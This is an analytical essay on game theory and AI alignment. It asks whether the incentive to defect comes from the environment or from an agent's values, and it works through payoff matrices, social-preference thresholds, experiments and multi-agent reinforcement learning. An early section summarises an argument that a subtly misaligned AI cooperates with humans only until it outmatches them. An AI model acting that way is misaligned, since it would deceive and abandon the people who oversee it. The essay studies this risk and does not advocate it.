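# Why incentives to defect depend on an agent's utility function and not on the environment alone

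## The claim, the reply, and what a payoff matrix records

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several parties do. One of its oldest subjects is defection, in which one party gains while the group as a whole loses. A fisherman who takes more than his share from a common lake defects on the others who fish there. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend, have borrowed the term because a capable AI system might get further by deceiving people or taking their resources than by working with them.

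Some writers place the incentive to defect in the situation. On their view, if taking more is advantageous, it is advantageous no matter who does it. Others reply that an action is advantageous only relative to what the agent wants, so the same situation can tempt one agent and not another. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions, whether a person, a firm or a program. The disagreement matters for training AI systems because training changes the agent and leaves most of the world as it was. If the incentive lay wholly in the world, training would be the wrong tool for removing it.

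### The case for the environment

Richard Juggins argues for something close to the first view in his 2025 essay *Making alignment a law of the universe*. He holds that the structure of the environment determines which things are instrumentally valuable, meaning that they help an agent towards its goals without being goals themselves, as money usually does. His main example is gravity. His ten-month-old daughter would happily crawl headfirst off the bed, and she will learn about falling whatever else she comes to want, because things fall in her environment. He thinks social environments work the same way. Politeness is useful among people who help the polite, and believing in a flat earth may be useful to someone whose friends all believe in it.

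Applied to AI, the argument is that arithmetic, acquiring resources and staying in operation help with a great many goals, so an advanced learner that lacks one of these skills will tend to pick it up unprompted. Nothing corrects misaligned goals in the same way. A system whose goals are slightly off has reason to stay on good terms with humans while they can still compete with it, since a conflict might go badly. Once it far outmatches them, it loses that reason, and nothing pushes its goals back towards the intended ones. Juggins therefore concludes that "the default case is misalignment".

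The argument is strong because it assumes little. The agent need not be malicious or have any particular goal, as long as its goal leaves out human welfare. Given such a goal and a fixed balance of power, the facts determine which actions are useful. It is easy to move from there to the stronger claim that when the environment makes defection advantageous, no training of the agent can remove the incentive.

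Juggins does not take that step, and parts of his essay count against it. He grants that a system with exactly the right final goal would value being aligned for its own sake, but he worries about systems whose goals are only roughly right. The remedy he proposes is also a kind of training. One language model would revise another model's training text so that kindness to humans becomes a useful pattern for the second model and scheming does not. The second model would then be compared with one trained on the original text. When a reader asked whether an agent's environment would be any easier to align permanently than the agent itself, Juggins answered that it would not, and that the two tasks are equivalent if the aim is perfect alignment.

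The answer makes sense only because the essay uses "environment" for both the material an agent learns from, which shapes what it comes to value, and the setting in which it later acts, which determines what each action leads to. It is better to use the word only for the second, meaning the available actions and the outcomes of each combination of them, without including how anyone values those outcomes. Under this definition, editing the training text is a way of changing the agent, and Juggins's proposal is an instance of the reply to the bold claim.

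That reply starts from his own definition. Something is instrumentally valuable if it helps an agent reach its goals, so its value depends partly on those goals. The gravity example makes this easy to overlook because knowing how things fall helps with almost any goal. Whether taking power is as widely useful depends on the range of possible goals, and attributing the incentive to the environment doesn't settle that question.

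### Tips in a jar

A homely case helps to keep the pieces apart. Ana and Ben wait tables in a café. Each collects £40 in cash tips in an evening and can either put the money in a jar or pocket it. At closing the owner adds half as much again to whatever the jar holds and splits the result equally between them. Those rules and what they lead to are the environment. The material payoffs are the pounds each takes home, with Ana's first in each pair:

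| | Ben uses the jar | Ben pockets |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana uses the jar** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Ana pockets** | 70, 30 | 40, 40 |

To predict what Ana will do, we need her utility function as well as the table. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much she values it, such that she prefers the action with the higher expected number. If she cares only about her own pounds, her utility for each outcome is the first number in the pair. If Ben is her brother and she values his pounds as much as her own, her utility is the sum of the two numbers.

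We also need to know what she believes. Suppose Ana, the devoted sister, suspects that the owner secretly keeps half of the jar and adds nothing. She then expects £40 in the jar to come back as £20 between the two of them, so she pockets her tips for Ben's sake as much as her own. An onlooker who knew only the true rules would think she was selfish. We could make the same mistake with a trained agent, whose behaviour may change because its values changed or because its beliefs about the world did.

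If both waiters know the rules and care only about their own pounds, pocketing is the dominant action for each, meaning that it is best whatever the other does. If Ben shares, Ana gets £70 by pocketing and £60 by sharing. If Ben pockets, she gets £40 by pocketing and £30 by sharing. The same holds for Ben, so both pocket and take home £40 each, although they would have had £60 each if both had shared. This outcome is also the game's only equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing only its own action.

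This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) states the general form with four payoffs, T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, where T > R > P > S. In the café they are 70, 60, 40 and 30. The name comes from a story about two robbers whom the police hold in separate cells. In the version told in the encyclopedia's *Game Theory*, a robber who confesses alone goes free while the other serves ten years. If both confess, they serve five years each, and if neither does, they serve two years each for stealing the getaway car. Confessing is dominant because it gives a robber a shorter sentence whatever the other does.

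The incentive to confess remains under several changes to the situation, which is part of why people come to think of it as a feature of the situation. It remains if the robbers can talk beforehand, because neither can enforce a promise. It also remains if the second robber sees what the first has done before choosing. The second does better by confessing in either case, and the first can work this out, so the first confesses too.

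But the story depends on a detail that readers tend to overlook, which is that both prisoners, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, care much more about their own freedom than about their accomplice's welfare. The prosecutor controls the sentences but not what the prisoners care about. Without this detail, nobody could predict from the prison terms what either prisoner will do.

### Two readings of the same table

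A payoff matrix is a table that gives each player's payoff for each combination of actions. Its entries may be material payoffs, such as pounds or years in prison. In that case, "rational players defect in a prisoner's dilemma" is a claim about players who care only about their own pounds or years, and it is false of the devoted siblings. The entries may instead be utilities, which already account for everything the players care about, including affection and scruples.

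Game theorists officially use the second reading. A payoff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, is just the number that a player's utility function assigns to an outcome, and for simple games only the order of the numbers matters. The robbers' payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0, and any other numbers in the same order would do. Here is the café on this reading, when each sibling values the other's pounds fully:

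| | Ben uses the jar | Ben pockets |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana uses the jar** | 120, 120 | 100, 100 |
| **Ana pockets** | 100, 100 | 80, 80 |

The jar is now dominant for both. The owner, the rules and the pounds are what they were, and the prisoner's dilemma has gone. (Full concern is more than the siblings need; how little would do is a matter of the weight w that each puts on the other's pounds.)

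The economist Ken Binmore has argued this point forcefully, and Lehtinen (2011) collects his statements of it in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*. To fill in the matrix, Binmore would first ask what Adam would do if he knew that Eve was going to cooperate. If Adam would defect, the analyst writes a larger number for that outcome than for mutual cooperation. The analyst then asks the same question supposing that Eve defects. If the numbers have the order of a prisoner's dilemma, Adam defects, because the numbers record what he would choose. If he cooperates, the matrix is wrong and he was never in a prisoner's dilemma. On this view, sympathy and commitment must be accounted for when the matrix is built, before the analysis begins. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, calls the analysis of the game "trivial" and wonders why scholars feel such a need to deny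 it.

Lehtinen agrees that players in a true prisoner's dilemma defect, and that a cooperator's payoff table must have left something out, but he denies that choices can define the payoffs. An observer of a game sees only the outcome the players reach, never their choices among the other outcomes, and the players themselves never get to pick freely from the four cells. Both players would choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection if offered only those two outcomes, yet nobody infers from this that they will cooperate. Lehtinen therefore treats payoffs as representing preferences that the players already have when the game begins.

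This disagreement matters for training. If choices defined preferences, then "training changed the agent's values" and "training changed what the agent does" would mean the same thing. On Lehtinen's view, one can be true and the other false, because an agent may cooperate in every observed case and still rank the outcomes in a way that leads it to defect in the next one. His view seems better here, since the question is whether a change in behavior comes from a change in values.

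Unselfishness alone does not remove the dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the payoffs need not represent self-interest, and that agents who rationally pursue goals of any kind may achieve less than if they had not pursued them rationally. Suppose Ana gives every pound she earns to a cat shelter and Ben gives every pound to a school, and neither cares about the other's cause. They face the same payoff matrix as two people who want the money for themselves. The siblings escaped the dilemma because their values overlapped, and an AI system trained to be selfless in the service of its own project would lack that overlap.

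The statement that rational players defect in a prisoner's dilemma can't support the claim that incentives to defect depend on the environment alone. If the payoffs are utilities, the statement is true by definition and gives no information about any environment. If they are material payoffs, the statement needs a further premise about what the players value, which training might change.

### Turner's definition of defection

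So far "defect" has been a label for one row of a table. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, gave the word a general definition in a 2020 post, *What counts as defection?*, crediting the formal proposal to Michael Dennis. Start from some combination of strategies s. Write πᵢ for player i's payoff, s₋ᵢ for what everyone except i does in s, and αⱼ for the weight, never negative, that player j has in the group's total. Player i defects against s by switching to action a when two conditions hold together:

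- πᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) > πᵢ(s), so player i gains;
- Σⱼ αⱼ πⱼ(a, s₋ᵢ) < Σⱼ αⱼ πⱼ(s), so the weighted total of the group falls.

In the café, with equal weights and payoffs in pounds, Ana defects when she pockets her tips while Ben shares his. Her payoff rises from 60 to 70, and the total falls from 120 to 100. For Turner, players cooperate when they keep to a combination although one of them could defect.

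The definition does not always match the traditional label. Take a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4. If one player leaves mutual cooperation, the total falls from 6 to 4, so the move is also a defection in Turner's sense. Now raise T to 8. The order T > R > P > S still holds, but a lone defector raises the total from 6 to 8, so the move fails the second condition. The player left with 0 can still defect in Turner's sense by switching, which raises that player's payoff to 1 but lowers the total from 8 to 2.

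In a common-payoff game, where all players have the same payoff function, nobody can defect, because anything that raises one player's payoff raises everyone's and the total can't fall. Nobody can defect in a constant-sum game with equal weights either, because the total never changes. But if your losses count double in the group's total, my taking one unit from you is a defection. Nobody can defect from an equilibrium, because no player gains by changing strategy alone. Once Ana and Ben are both pocketing their tips, neither is defecting relative to that outcome, even though it is a bad one.

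The constant-sum result shows that the absence of defection isn't necessarily good. Two armies fighting over a fixed strip of land cannot defect on each other in this sense, even though they are in conflict. Training could eliminate defection either by making agents' values identical or by making them exactly opposed, and only the first would be welcome.

We have to choose whether π records utilities or material payoffs such as pounds. If it records utilities, the reply takes its purest form in the common-payoff result, which is that agents who share one utility function cannot defect in any environment. If it records pounds, the siblings can still defect, since pocketing still satisfies both conditions, but they have no reason to do it. The material version is more useful for asking what training can achieve, because it keeps the description of the act fixed while the agents' values vary.

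Readers of Turner's post raised a related objection. The second condition adds one player's payoff to another's, which ordinary utility theory does not justify because each player's utilities are measured on a separate scale. One commenter imagined taking milk from a neighbour who is out and leaving potatoes in exchange. Market prices would show whether the swap was fair, but a desert island has no market, and anyone free to choose how the two people's payoffs are weighted could excuse the swap by insisting that he feels things more strongly. Turner replied that his definition takes the weights as given and uses them to identify defections, and that he was not trying to say where the weights should come from. He meant the definition to describe behaviour, not prescribe it. He later agreed that comparability between people was a strong assumption and promised to add a note.

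In a discussion the following year, another commenter complained that Turner's payoffs were a hybrid of utility and resources, because he seemed to add them up like goods and then give the players a further utility function over them. Turner answered that the payoffs did represent utility, and that he only wanted to avoid assuming that players always choose their best response. The complaint still has some force. Payoffs counted in pounds, copies or computing time can legitimately be added, and counting them this way largely answers the first objection too. But the numbers then no longer represent what the players want, so one has to supply the utility function separately.

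### Is the reply a tautology?

If utility is whatever an agent acts to increase, then the reply that changing the utility function may change the best action is true by definition, and tells us nothing about any actual agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that game theorists who follow the economist Paul Samuelson intend "agents act so as to maximize their utility" as a tautology, useful for fixing the meaning of terms. An engineer who hopes to train the incentive to defect out of a system needs more than a definition.

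Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, addresses the same worry about human beings. He concedes that, with enough parameters, any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, which invites the objection that doing so is a "tautological exercise". His test is whether a function fitted to behaviour in one situation predicts behaviour in new ones. In laboratory prisoner's dilemmas, somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play. A utility function in which people care about a stranger's winnings could be fitted to this result. But cooperation declines when subjects play such games repeatedly with new partners each time. Binmore cites two independent surveys of public-goods experiments, both of which found that 90 per cent of subjects end up contributing nothing. He thinks newcomers cooperate out of a habit from daily life, where they will meet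 the same people again and can expect retaliation, and that they drop the habit once they learn that the laboratory is different.

Binmore's reading of the experiments is disputed. Other economists, including Ernst Fehr, read them as evidence of real concern for others, and Binmore himself allows that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers and a few will make large ones. Whoever is right about the human subjects, his test also applies to trained agents. An agent that cooperates in the situations where it learned to do so may have changed its values, or it may have picked up a habit that more experience will undo.

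The charge of tautology is a fair criticism of the reply, but it doesn't rescue the bold claim that no change in the agent could remove the incentive. A single utility function under which the incentive disappears is enough to refute that claim, and the siblings have one. But writing down a utility function is easy, and it leaves two factual questions open. One is whether training can change a real agent's values far enough, in a way that holds up outside the situations it trained on. The other is what happens to the agent afterwards. Suppose the café owner dismisses anyone who takes home less than £35 in an evening, and Ben, who doesn't return his sister's concern for him, pockets his tips every night. Ana still values his pounds as much as her own. If she shares her tips, she takes home £30 and loses her job. If she pockets them, she takes home £40 and keeps her job. Her wages are useful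 for nearly everything she cares about, including Ben, so she still has a reason to pocket her tips.

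## A prisoner's dilemma between agents that care about each other

In the original café, without the threat of dismissal, Ana shares her tips if she values Ben's pounds as much as her own, but she could care much less about him and still share. Putting her £40 in the jar costs her £10 and brings Ben an extra £30, whatever he does with his own tips. So she shares if £30 for Ben is worth more to her than £10 for herself, which means she values each of his pounds at more than a third of one of her own.

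### The price of cooperating

The same comparison works for any two-player dilemma with payoffs T, R, P and S. If an agent receives a material payoff x and the other receives y, the agent's utility is x + w·y, where w is how much it values one unit of the other's payoff relative to one unit of its own. A selfish agent has w = 0 and a devoted sibling has w = 1.

Suppose the other agent cooperates. Cooperating then has utility R + wR and defecting has utility T + wS, so cooperating is better when

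w > (T − R) / (R − S).

If the other agent defects, cooperating has utility S + wT and defecting has utility P + wP, so cooperating is better when

w > (P − S) / (T − P).

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives the same two thresholds. The top of each fraction is what the agent gives up by cooperating, and the bottom is what the other gains. The fraction is therefore the price of giving the other agent one unit, and the agent cooperates if its concern for the other exceeds that price. (The weight need not come from affection. Two learning agents that pay each other a fixed share of their rewards will also act as if w were positive.)

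Here are three prisoner's dilemmas with their thresholds:

| T, R, P, S | w needed against a cooperator | w needed against a defector | Result when both have w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Cooperation is dominant |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 | Chicken |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1/3 | 1 | Stag hunt |

The first matrix is the café game with each payoff multiplied by ten and then increased by 30. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) use the same matrix as an example in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a research agenda on how advanced AI systems might come to cooperate. They observe that defecting is strictly dominant for each agent, which is correct if the numbers are utilities. If the numbers are material payoffs, cooperating is strictly dominant for every agent with w above 1/3.

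In this matrix, behaviour changes abruptly as w rises. Training that raised both agents' w from 0 to 0.3 would change their values considerably without changing their behaviour, but a further rise to 0.35 would make both cooperate. Someone who watched only their behaviour would think the training was useless until the agents began to cooperate.

The thresholds are equal here because cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by one unit whatever the other agent does. When T − R differs from P − S, the thresholds differ, and an agent whose w lies between them has no dominant action.

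### Chicken and the stag hunt

These are the utilities in the second and third matrices when both agents have w = 0.5:

| Material payoffs | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates alone | Agent defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 4.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

In the second matrix, each agent wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If the other cooperates, defecting gives 5 rather than 4.5, and if the other defects, cooperating gives 2.5 rather than 1.5. This is a game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each driver prefers to go straight if the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash.

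Chicken has two equilibria in which one agent cooperates and the other defects. In a third, each agent cooperates with probability 2/3, so both defect one time in nine. Because of the added concern, mutual defection, the worst outcome for the pair, is no longer an equilibrium. But each agent still wants to be the one who defects, so it now has a reason to convince the other that it will never back down.

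The game in the third matrix is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each hunts the stag if the other will and a hare otherwise. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Both agents prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 4.5 each instead of 3, but an agent that expects the other to defect does best by defecting. With w = 0.5, an agent does better by cooperating only if it thinks the probability that the other will cooperate is above 2/3.

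Economists also call the stag hunt the assurance game, a name that goes back to Amartya Sen's *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967). Sen distinguished the assurance problem from the isolation paradox, a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the isolation paradox, each person prefers not to contribute whatever the others do, so a promise to contribute needs enforcement. In the assurance problem, each person will contribute if they trust the others to do the same. Raising w to 0.5 in the third matrix therefore removes the need for enforcement, but each agent still needs to trust the other to cooperate.

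How much trust an agent needs depends on its w. Write q for the probability that the other cooperates, and K for (T − R) − (P − S). Hashidate shows that cooperating is best when w is at least

[(P − S) + qK] / [(T − P) − qK].

This gives the threshold against a defector at q = 0 and against a cooperator at q = 1. One of Hashidate's examples is the third matrix with 2 subtracted from every payoff, which doesn't affect the choice. Each agent knows its own w but not the other's, and the weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. With the same payoffs, values and facts about the population, everyone defects if they all expect defection and cooperates if they all expect cooperation.

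The bad equilibrium in this example is fragile, though. If each agent thinks the other has a 10 per cent chance of cooperating, cooperation is best for about 14 per cent of them under the formula. If they all then expect 14 per cent, 20 per cent cooperate, and the rate keeps rising as their expectations do. In a population where everyone has w = 0.5, nobody cooperates until the expected rate passes 2/3. A few agents with a high w can therefore matter more than the average w. Hashidate also shows that an agent which distrusts its estimate of the others, and guards against being wrong, may defect even when its best guess favours cooperating.

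Hashidate concludes from results like these that agents' beliefs about each other matter more for cooperation than their altruism does. But the model allows only weights between the two thresholds, where an agent's choice depends on its beliefs. Whatever its beliefs, an agent cooperates if w is above both thresholds and defects if w is below both.

Summarising a game in one number is also risky because the game may have two equilibria. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) adds a share of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff, and defines a game's selfishness level as the smallest share at which some equilibrium is best for the group. Adding a share s has the same effect as a weight of w = s/(1 + s). The first and third matrices both have a selfishness level of 1/2, which corresponds to w = 1/3, and the second has a level of 2. Just above w = 1/3, the first matrix has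 no bad equilibrium, but in the third, mutual defection remains an equilibrium until w reaches 1. A developer who wanted to rule out defection, not just make cooperation possible, would need the higher of the two thresholds.

### Changing only one of the two

So far both agents have had the same w. Now suppose that training gives one agent w = 0.5 while the other stays selfish. In the first matrix, the trained agent cooperates and the selfish agent defects, because these are their dominant strategies. The trained agent receives 0 and the selfish agent receives 4, whereas each received 1 before the training.

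The trained agent has chosen well by its own values. Its utility is 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, and defecting would have given it 1.5. The pair's total payoff has also doubled, from 2 to 4. But the trained agent's own material payoff is 0, so anyone who was relying on that payoff has lost out. If people use material payoffs to choose which agents to keep and copy, agents of this kind may not last.

The second matrix gives the same result with a larger gap in payoffs, 0 against 5. In the third, the trained agent's w of 0.5 is below the threshold of 1 needed to cooperate with a defector, so it defects too and both agents receive 2.

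In the third matrix, the training can still change what the selfish agent does if the agents move in turn. Suppose the selfish agent moves first and knows the other's values. If it cooperates, the trained agent cooperates and the selfish agent gets 3. If it defects, the trained agent defects and the selfish agent gets 2. It therefore cooperates, even though it doesn't care about the other agent. In the first matrix, the trained agent would cooperate in either case, so a selfish first mover defects and gets 4. Unlike unconditional concern, concern that depends on how the other agent behaves gives that agent a reason to behave well.

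In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones worse off. Such an agent's concern for another depends on which of them is ahead. Its utility is its material payoff minus b times the amount by which it is behind, or minus a times the amount by which it is ahead, where a is less than 1 and no larger than b. In terms of w, the agent has a positive weight of a/(1 − a) while it is ahead. While it is behind, its weight is negative, and it will give up some of its own payoff to reduce the other's.

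This agent cooperates against a cooperator if a exceeds (T − R)/(T − S), which is 1/4 in the first and third matrices and 2/5 in the second. It never cooperates against a defector, because that would lower its own payoff and leave it with less than the defector. If a is large enough for both agents, they therefore face a stag hunt in all three matrices. If a is large enough for only one of them, Fehr and Schmidt show that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when they move simultaneously. When they move in turn, a selfish first mover again has reason to cooperate, and Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who moved simultaneously.

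The drawback of this protection is that the more two agents hate being the sucker, the harder it is for them to start cooperating. In the first matrix, an agent with a = 0.5 and b = 1 cooperates only if it thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is above 5/6. With b = 4, that chance must be above 17/18.

*Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) shows that a partial change of values can make a group worse off when it mixes selfish agents with altruists who aim at everyone's welfare. In one of its examples, T = 22, R = 21, P = 20 and S = 1. Suppose that half the agents are selfish, half have w = 1, and they meet at random. If every altruist cooperates, the altruists average 11 and the selfish agents 21, so the overall average is 16. If nobody had cared about anyone else, everyone would have received 20.

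No altruist can raise the total payoff by switching to defection alone. Cooperating raises a pair's total by 19 units (from 23 to 42) when the other agent is an altruist, and lowers it by 17 (from 40 to 23) when the other agent is selfish. The average effect is a gain of one unit, so each altruist keeps cooperating, and together they lower the population's average payoff by 4 units. The altruists would also be in equilibrium if they all defected, which would be better for them but not for the selfish agents. The example is extreme, since a lone cooperator loses 19 units to give the other agent 2, but it disproves the general claim that more concern for others means better outcomes.

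### How much people care about each other

Researchers have measured regard for others most carefully in people. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. Each student made eight or eleven of these decisions, with 40 to 100 tokens to divide each time. A token could be worth a different number of ten-cent points to the giver and the receiver, so giving the other student a dollar cost between 25 cents and 4 dollars. The experimenters then paid out one randomly chosen decision.

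Varying the price tests whether a student's choices fit any utility function. A student who picks division A over B, and later picks B over something they rank above A, has no consistent ranking to maximise. Only 18 students broke a consistency rule, and only three of them by more than a trivial amount. Random choices would have broken the rules 78 per cent of the time in the eight-decision version. So the students' concern for others behaved like an ordinary preference, which responds to its price.

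Andreoni and Miller sorted their subjects by which of three simple rules their choices fitted best. About 47 per cent were closest to being selfish, 30 per cent to equalising the two payoffs, and 22 per cent to maximising the total. A fixed w describes the selfish subjects (w = 0) and the total-maximisers (w = 1) fairly well, but Fehr and Schmidt's theory fits the equalisers better.

In one budget, the price of giving a point was a third of a point, as in the café. Students had 40 tokens, each worth one point if kept and three to the recipient if passed on. A total-maximiser would pass on all 40, an equaliser 10 and a selfish student none. Given the number of students of each type, the predicted average was 12 tokens passed on, and the actual average was 12.8.

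Binmore judged such functions by whether they predict behaviour in a new situation. Andreoni and Miller applied theirs to their earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment, in which subjects played 200 rounds with randomly assigned partners and cooperated 20 per cent of the time. The fitted preferences implied a cooperation rate between 6.25 and 22.4 per cent. The prediction is imprecise because the upper figure counts people as cooperating if their fitted function makes them indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but it was not tuned to the result.

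Other experimenters have varied the payoffs of the dilemma itself. In a 2016 experiment that Hashidate reports, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini kept T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1, and changed only the reward for mutual cooperation. The thresholds follow from the formulas above:

| R | w needed against a cooperator | w needed against a defector | Subjects who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 23% |
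| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 34% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 51% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% |

Subjects cooperate more when they give up less by doing so, as the theory predicts, but the fit is not exact. If subjects correctly guessed how many others would cooperate, the w a subject needed in order to cooperate would be about 0.39 at both R = 3 and R = 4, yet about 50% more people cooperated at R = 4. Either their guesses were wrong, or something other than a fixed w affected their choices.

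Experiments with larger groups show how the rules and the players' values interact. In a public-goods game, each player can keep money or put it in a pool that pays something to everyone. In 1996 Fehr and Gächter ran a version with groups of four, in which each unit in the pool paid 0.4 to each member. Contributing a unit therefore cost the giver 0.6 and brought the other three 1.2 between them, so a player with w above 1/2 should contribute. Yet across the studies that Fehr and Schmidt collect, 73 per cent of subjects contributed nothing in the final round (Binmore cites a higher figure, 90 per cent). When Fehr and Gächter let the same subjects pay to fine each other after seeing the contributions, about 80 per cent contributed everything.

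The new rule lets players fine each other, but whether this gives them an incentive to contribute depends on what they value. If they all cared only about money, the rule would change nothing, because fining someone costs money and brings none back. It works because a minority of players dislike earning less than free-riders enough to pay to fine them, and the selfish players then contribute to avoid the fine. Fehr and Schmidt show that one player willing to punish free-riders may be enough to sustain full contributions in a group.

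### Larger stakes

Most of these experiments had stakes of a few dollars, and a level of concern that is safe at small stakes might not be safe at large ones, depending on the form the concern takes. Multiplying all four material payoffs by k multiplies every difference in the two thresholds by k, so k cancels and the thresholds don't change. An agent with w = 0.5 in the first matrix cooperates whether the stakes are £3 or £3 million, because the other's loss grows in proportion to its own gain from defecting.

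Now take an agent that cares nothing for the other's payoff but dislikes the act of defecting on a cooperator, as a person might dislike the guilt. Let this dislike be a fixed amount m, in the same units as the payoffs. Against a cooperator it compares kR with kT − m, and it defects once

k(T − R) > m.

In the first matrix, T − R = 1, so with m = 5 the agent cooperates with cooperators when k is below 5 and defects on them when k is above 5. At k = 10, defecting gives the agent 40 − 5 = 35, while cooperating gives it 30.

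An agent may both care about the other player and have a fixed dislike of defecting. It then defects on a cooperator when k[(T − R) − w(R − S)] exceeds m. If w is above the threshold, the bracket is negative and the agent won't defect however high the stakes are. If w is below the threshold, the agent will defect once k is large enough. With w = 0.3 and m = 5 in the first matrix, the bracket is 0.1, so the agent cooperates until k reaches 50, which is ten times the limit for an agent with the same dislike of defecting but no concern for the other player.

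The thresholds so far assume that the agent values each extra pound equally. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) replaces payoffs with their logarithms, so that a pound counts for more when its owner has little. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium when (1 + w) log R ≥ log T + w log S. Multiplying the payoffs by k still doesn't affect this condition, because it adds (1 + w) log k to both sides, but the thresholds for w are different. In the café, Ana would need a w of 0.22 to share with a sharer and about 0.51 to share with someone who pockets. Between those values, the café becomes a stag hunt. If cooperating with a defector would leave an agent with nothing, no finite w would make it cooperate, because the logarithm of a payoff falls without limit as the payoff approaches zero.

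A fixed dislike is also a rather poor picture of a principle. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) distinguishes sympathy from commitment. A sympathetic person feels better or worse as others do, which is roughly what w describes. A committed person does what she thinks is right even when it leaves her worse off, and she need not be doing it to avoid guilt. Sen objects that economists use one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. Someone with no use for these distinctions, he writes, "must be a bit of a fool". He proposes that people also rank the preference orderings they could have. Two prisoners might keep their selfish preferences but choose to act as if they were in an assurance game, and both would then do better by their selfish preferences.

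Binmore would answer that people who act this way were never in a prisoner's dilemma, and that the analyst should write down different payoffs. To predict an agent's behaviour, it is more useful to know whether the agent would abandon its principle for a large enough gain. If it never would, the principle has the same effect as an m larger than any stakes the agent will meet. If it would, the calculation above still applies, whatever one calls the agent's motive.

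The evidence from people on this point is thin. In Andreoni and Miller, when giving a dollar cost the giver a dollar, students gave away 24.5 per cent of $6 and 23 per cent of $10, which fits a concern for others that grows with the stakes. But they gave away only 16.9 per cent of $8, an amount used in only one session. All of these sums are too small to show how people would act when the stakes are high.

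Experiments with the ultimatum game have used much higher stakes. One player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Most offers lie between 40 and 50 per cent, and responders frequently reject low ones. Fehr and Schmidt report that these patterns hold in an Indonesian experiment where the sum was worth three months' income. Turning down a fifth of the money there means giving up more than two weeks' income, so the responders' resentment evidently grew with the sum. But resentment at being behind differs from concern for the other player, and a proposer who fears rejection will offer a good share even without caring about the responder.

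The difference between w and m may not affect a trained agent's behavior until the stakes rise. In the third matrix, an agent with w = 0.5 and no fixed dislike acts the same as one with w = 0 and m = 5. Both cooperate with anyone they know will cooperate and defect against anyone they know will defect. At six times the stakes, the first agent still cooperates with a cooperator, because it gets a utility of 27 by cooperating and 24 by defecting. The second agent defects, because it gets 18 by cooperating and 24 − 5 = 19 by defecting.

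## Learning agents in a simulated commons

A player in a prisoner's dilemma defects in a single move, whereas a fisherman on a shared lake defects through a series of choices. Each day he decides where to cast and when to stop, and he is overfishing only if his total catch exceeds his share. Researchers study dilemmas like his with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numbers called rewards, and comes to favour the actions that bring more reward in the long run. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action based on what it can observe.

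*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "sequential social dilemma" for situations in which cooperating and defecting are whole policies. To test whether a simulated world contains one, the researchers choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and class low-scoring policies as cooperative and high-scoring ones as defecting. They then let pairs of policies play full episodes and average the rewards to estimate T, R, P and S. The world contains a dilemma if mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection (R > P), better than being exploited (R > S), and better than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (2R > T + S). There must also be a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The reason is greed alone in Chicken, fear alone in the stag hunt,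 and both in the prisoner's dilemma.

Researchers in this field usually count the reward function, the rule that turns events into rewards, as part of the environment. But the reward function is also the nearest thing these agents have to values, so this makes it hard to ask whether an incentive comes from the environment or from the agent's values. It is clearer to treat the environment as just the map, the apples and the rules of movement, the apples an agent collects as its material payoff, and the reward function as its utility function.

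### Scarce apples, same rewards

In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues' best-known game, two agents move around a grid collecting apples. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it reaches, and the apple disappears for a fixed number of frames before it grows back. Each agent can also fire a beam in a straight line, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Agents get no reward for a hit, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself while the other agent is away.

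Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps in many versions of this world, varying how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit player stayed out, but keeping the reward function the same. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. When apples were so abundant that one agent couldn't pick them as fast as they grew, the agents did not learn to attack, since removing the rival would have gained them nothing.

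The experimenters created and removed the incentive to defect without changing what the agents were rewarded for. This is good evidence for part of the claim that such incentives lie in the environment. But every agent was selfish, so the comparison can't show what would have happened if the agents had other values.

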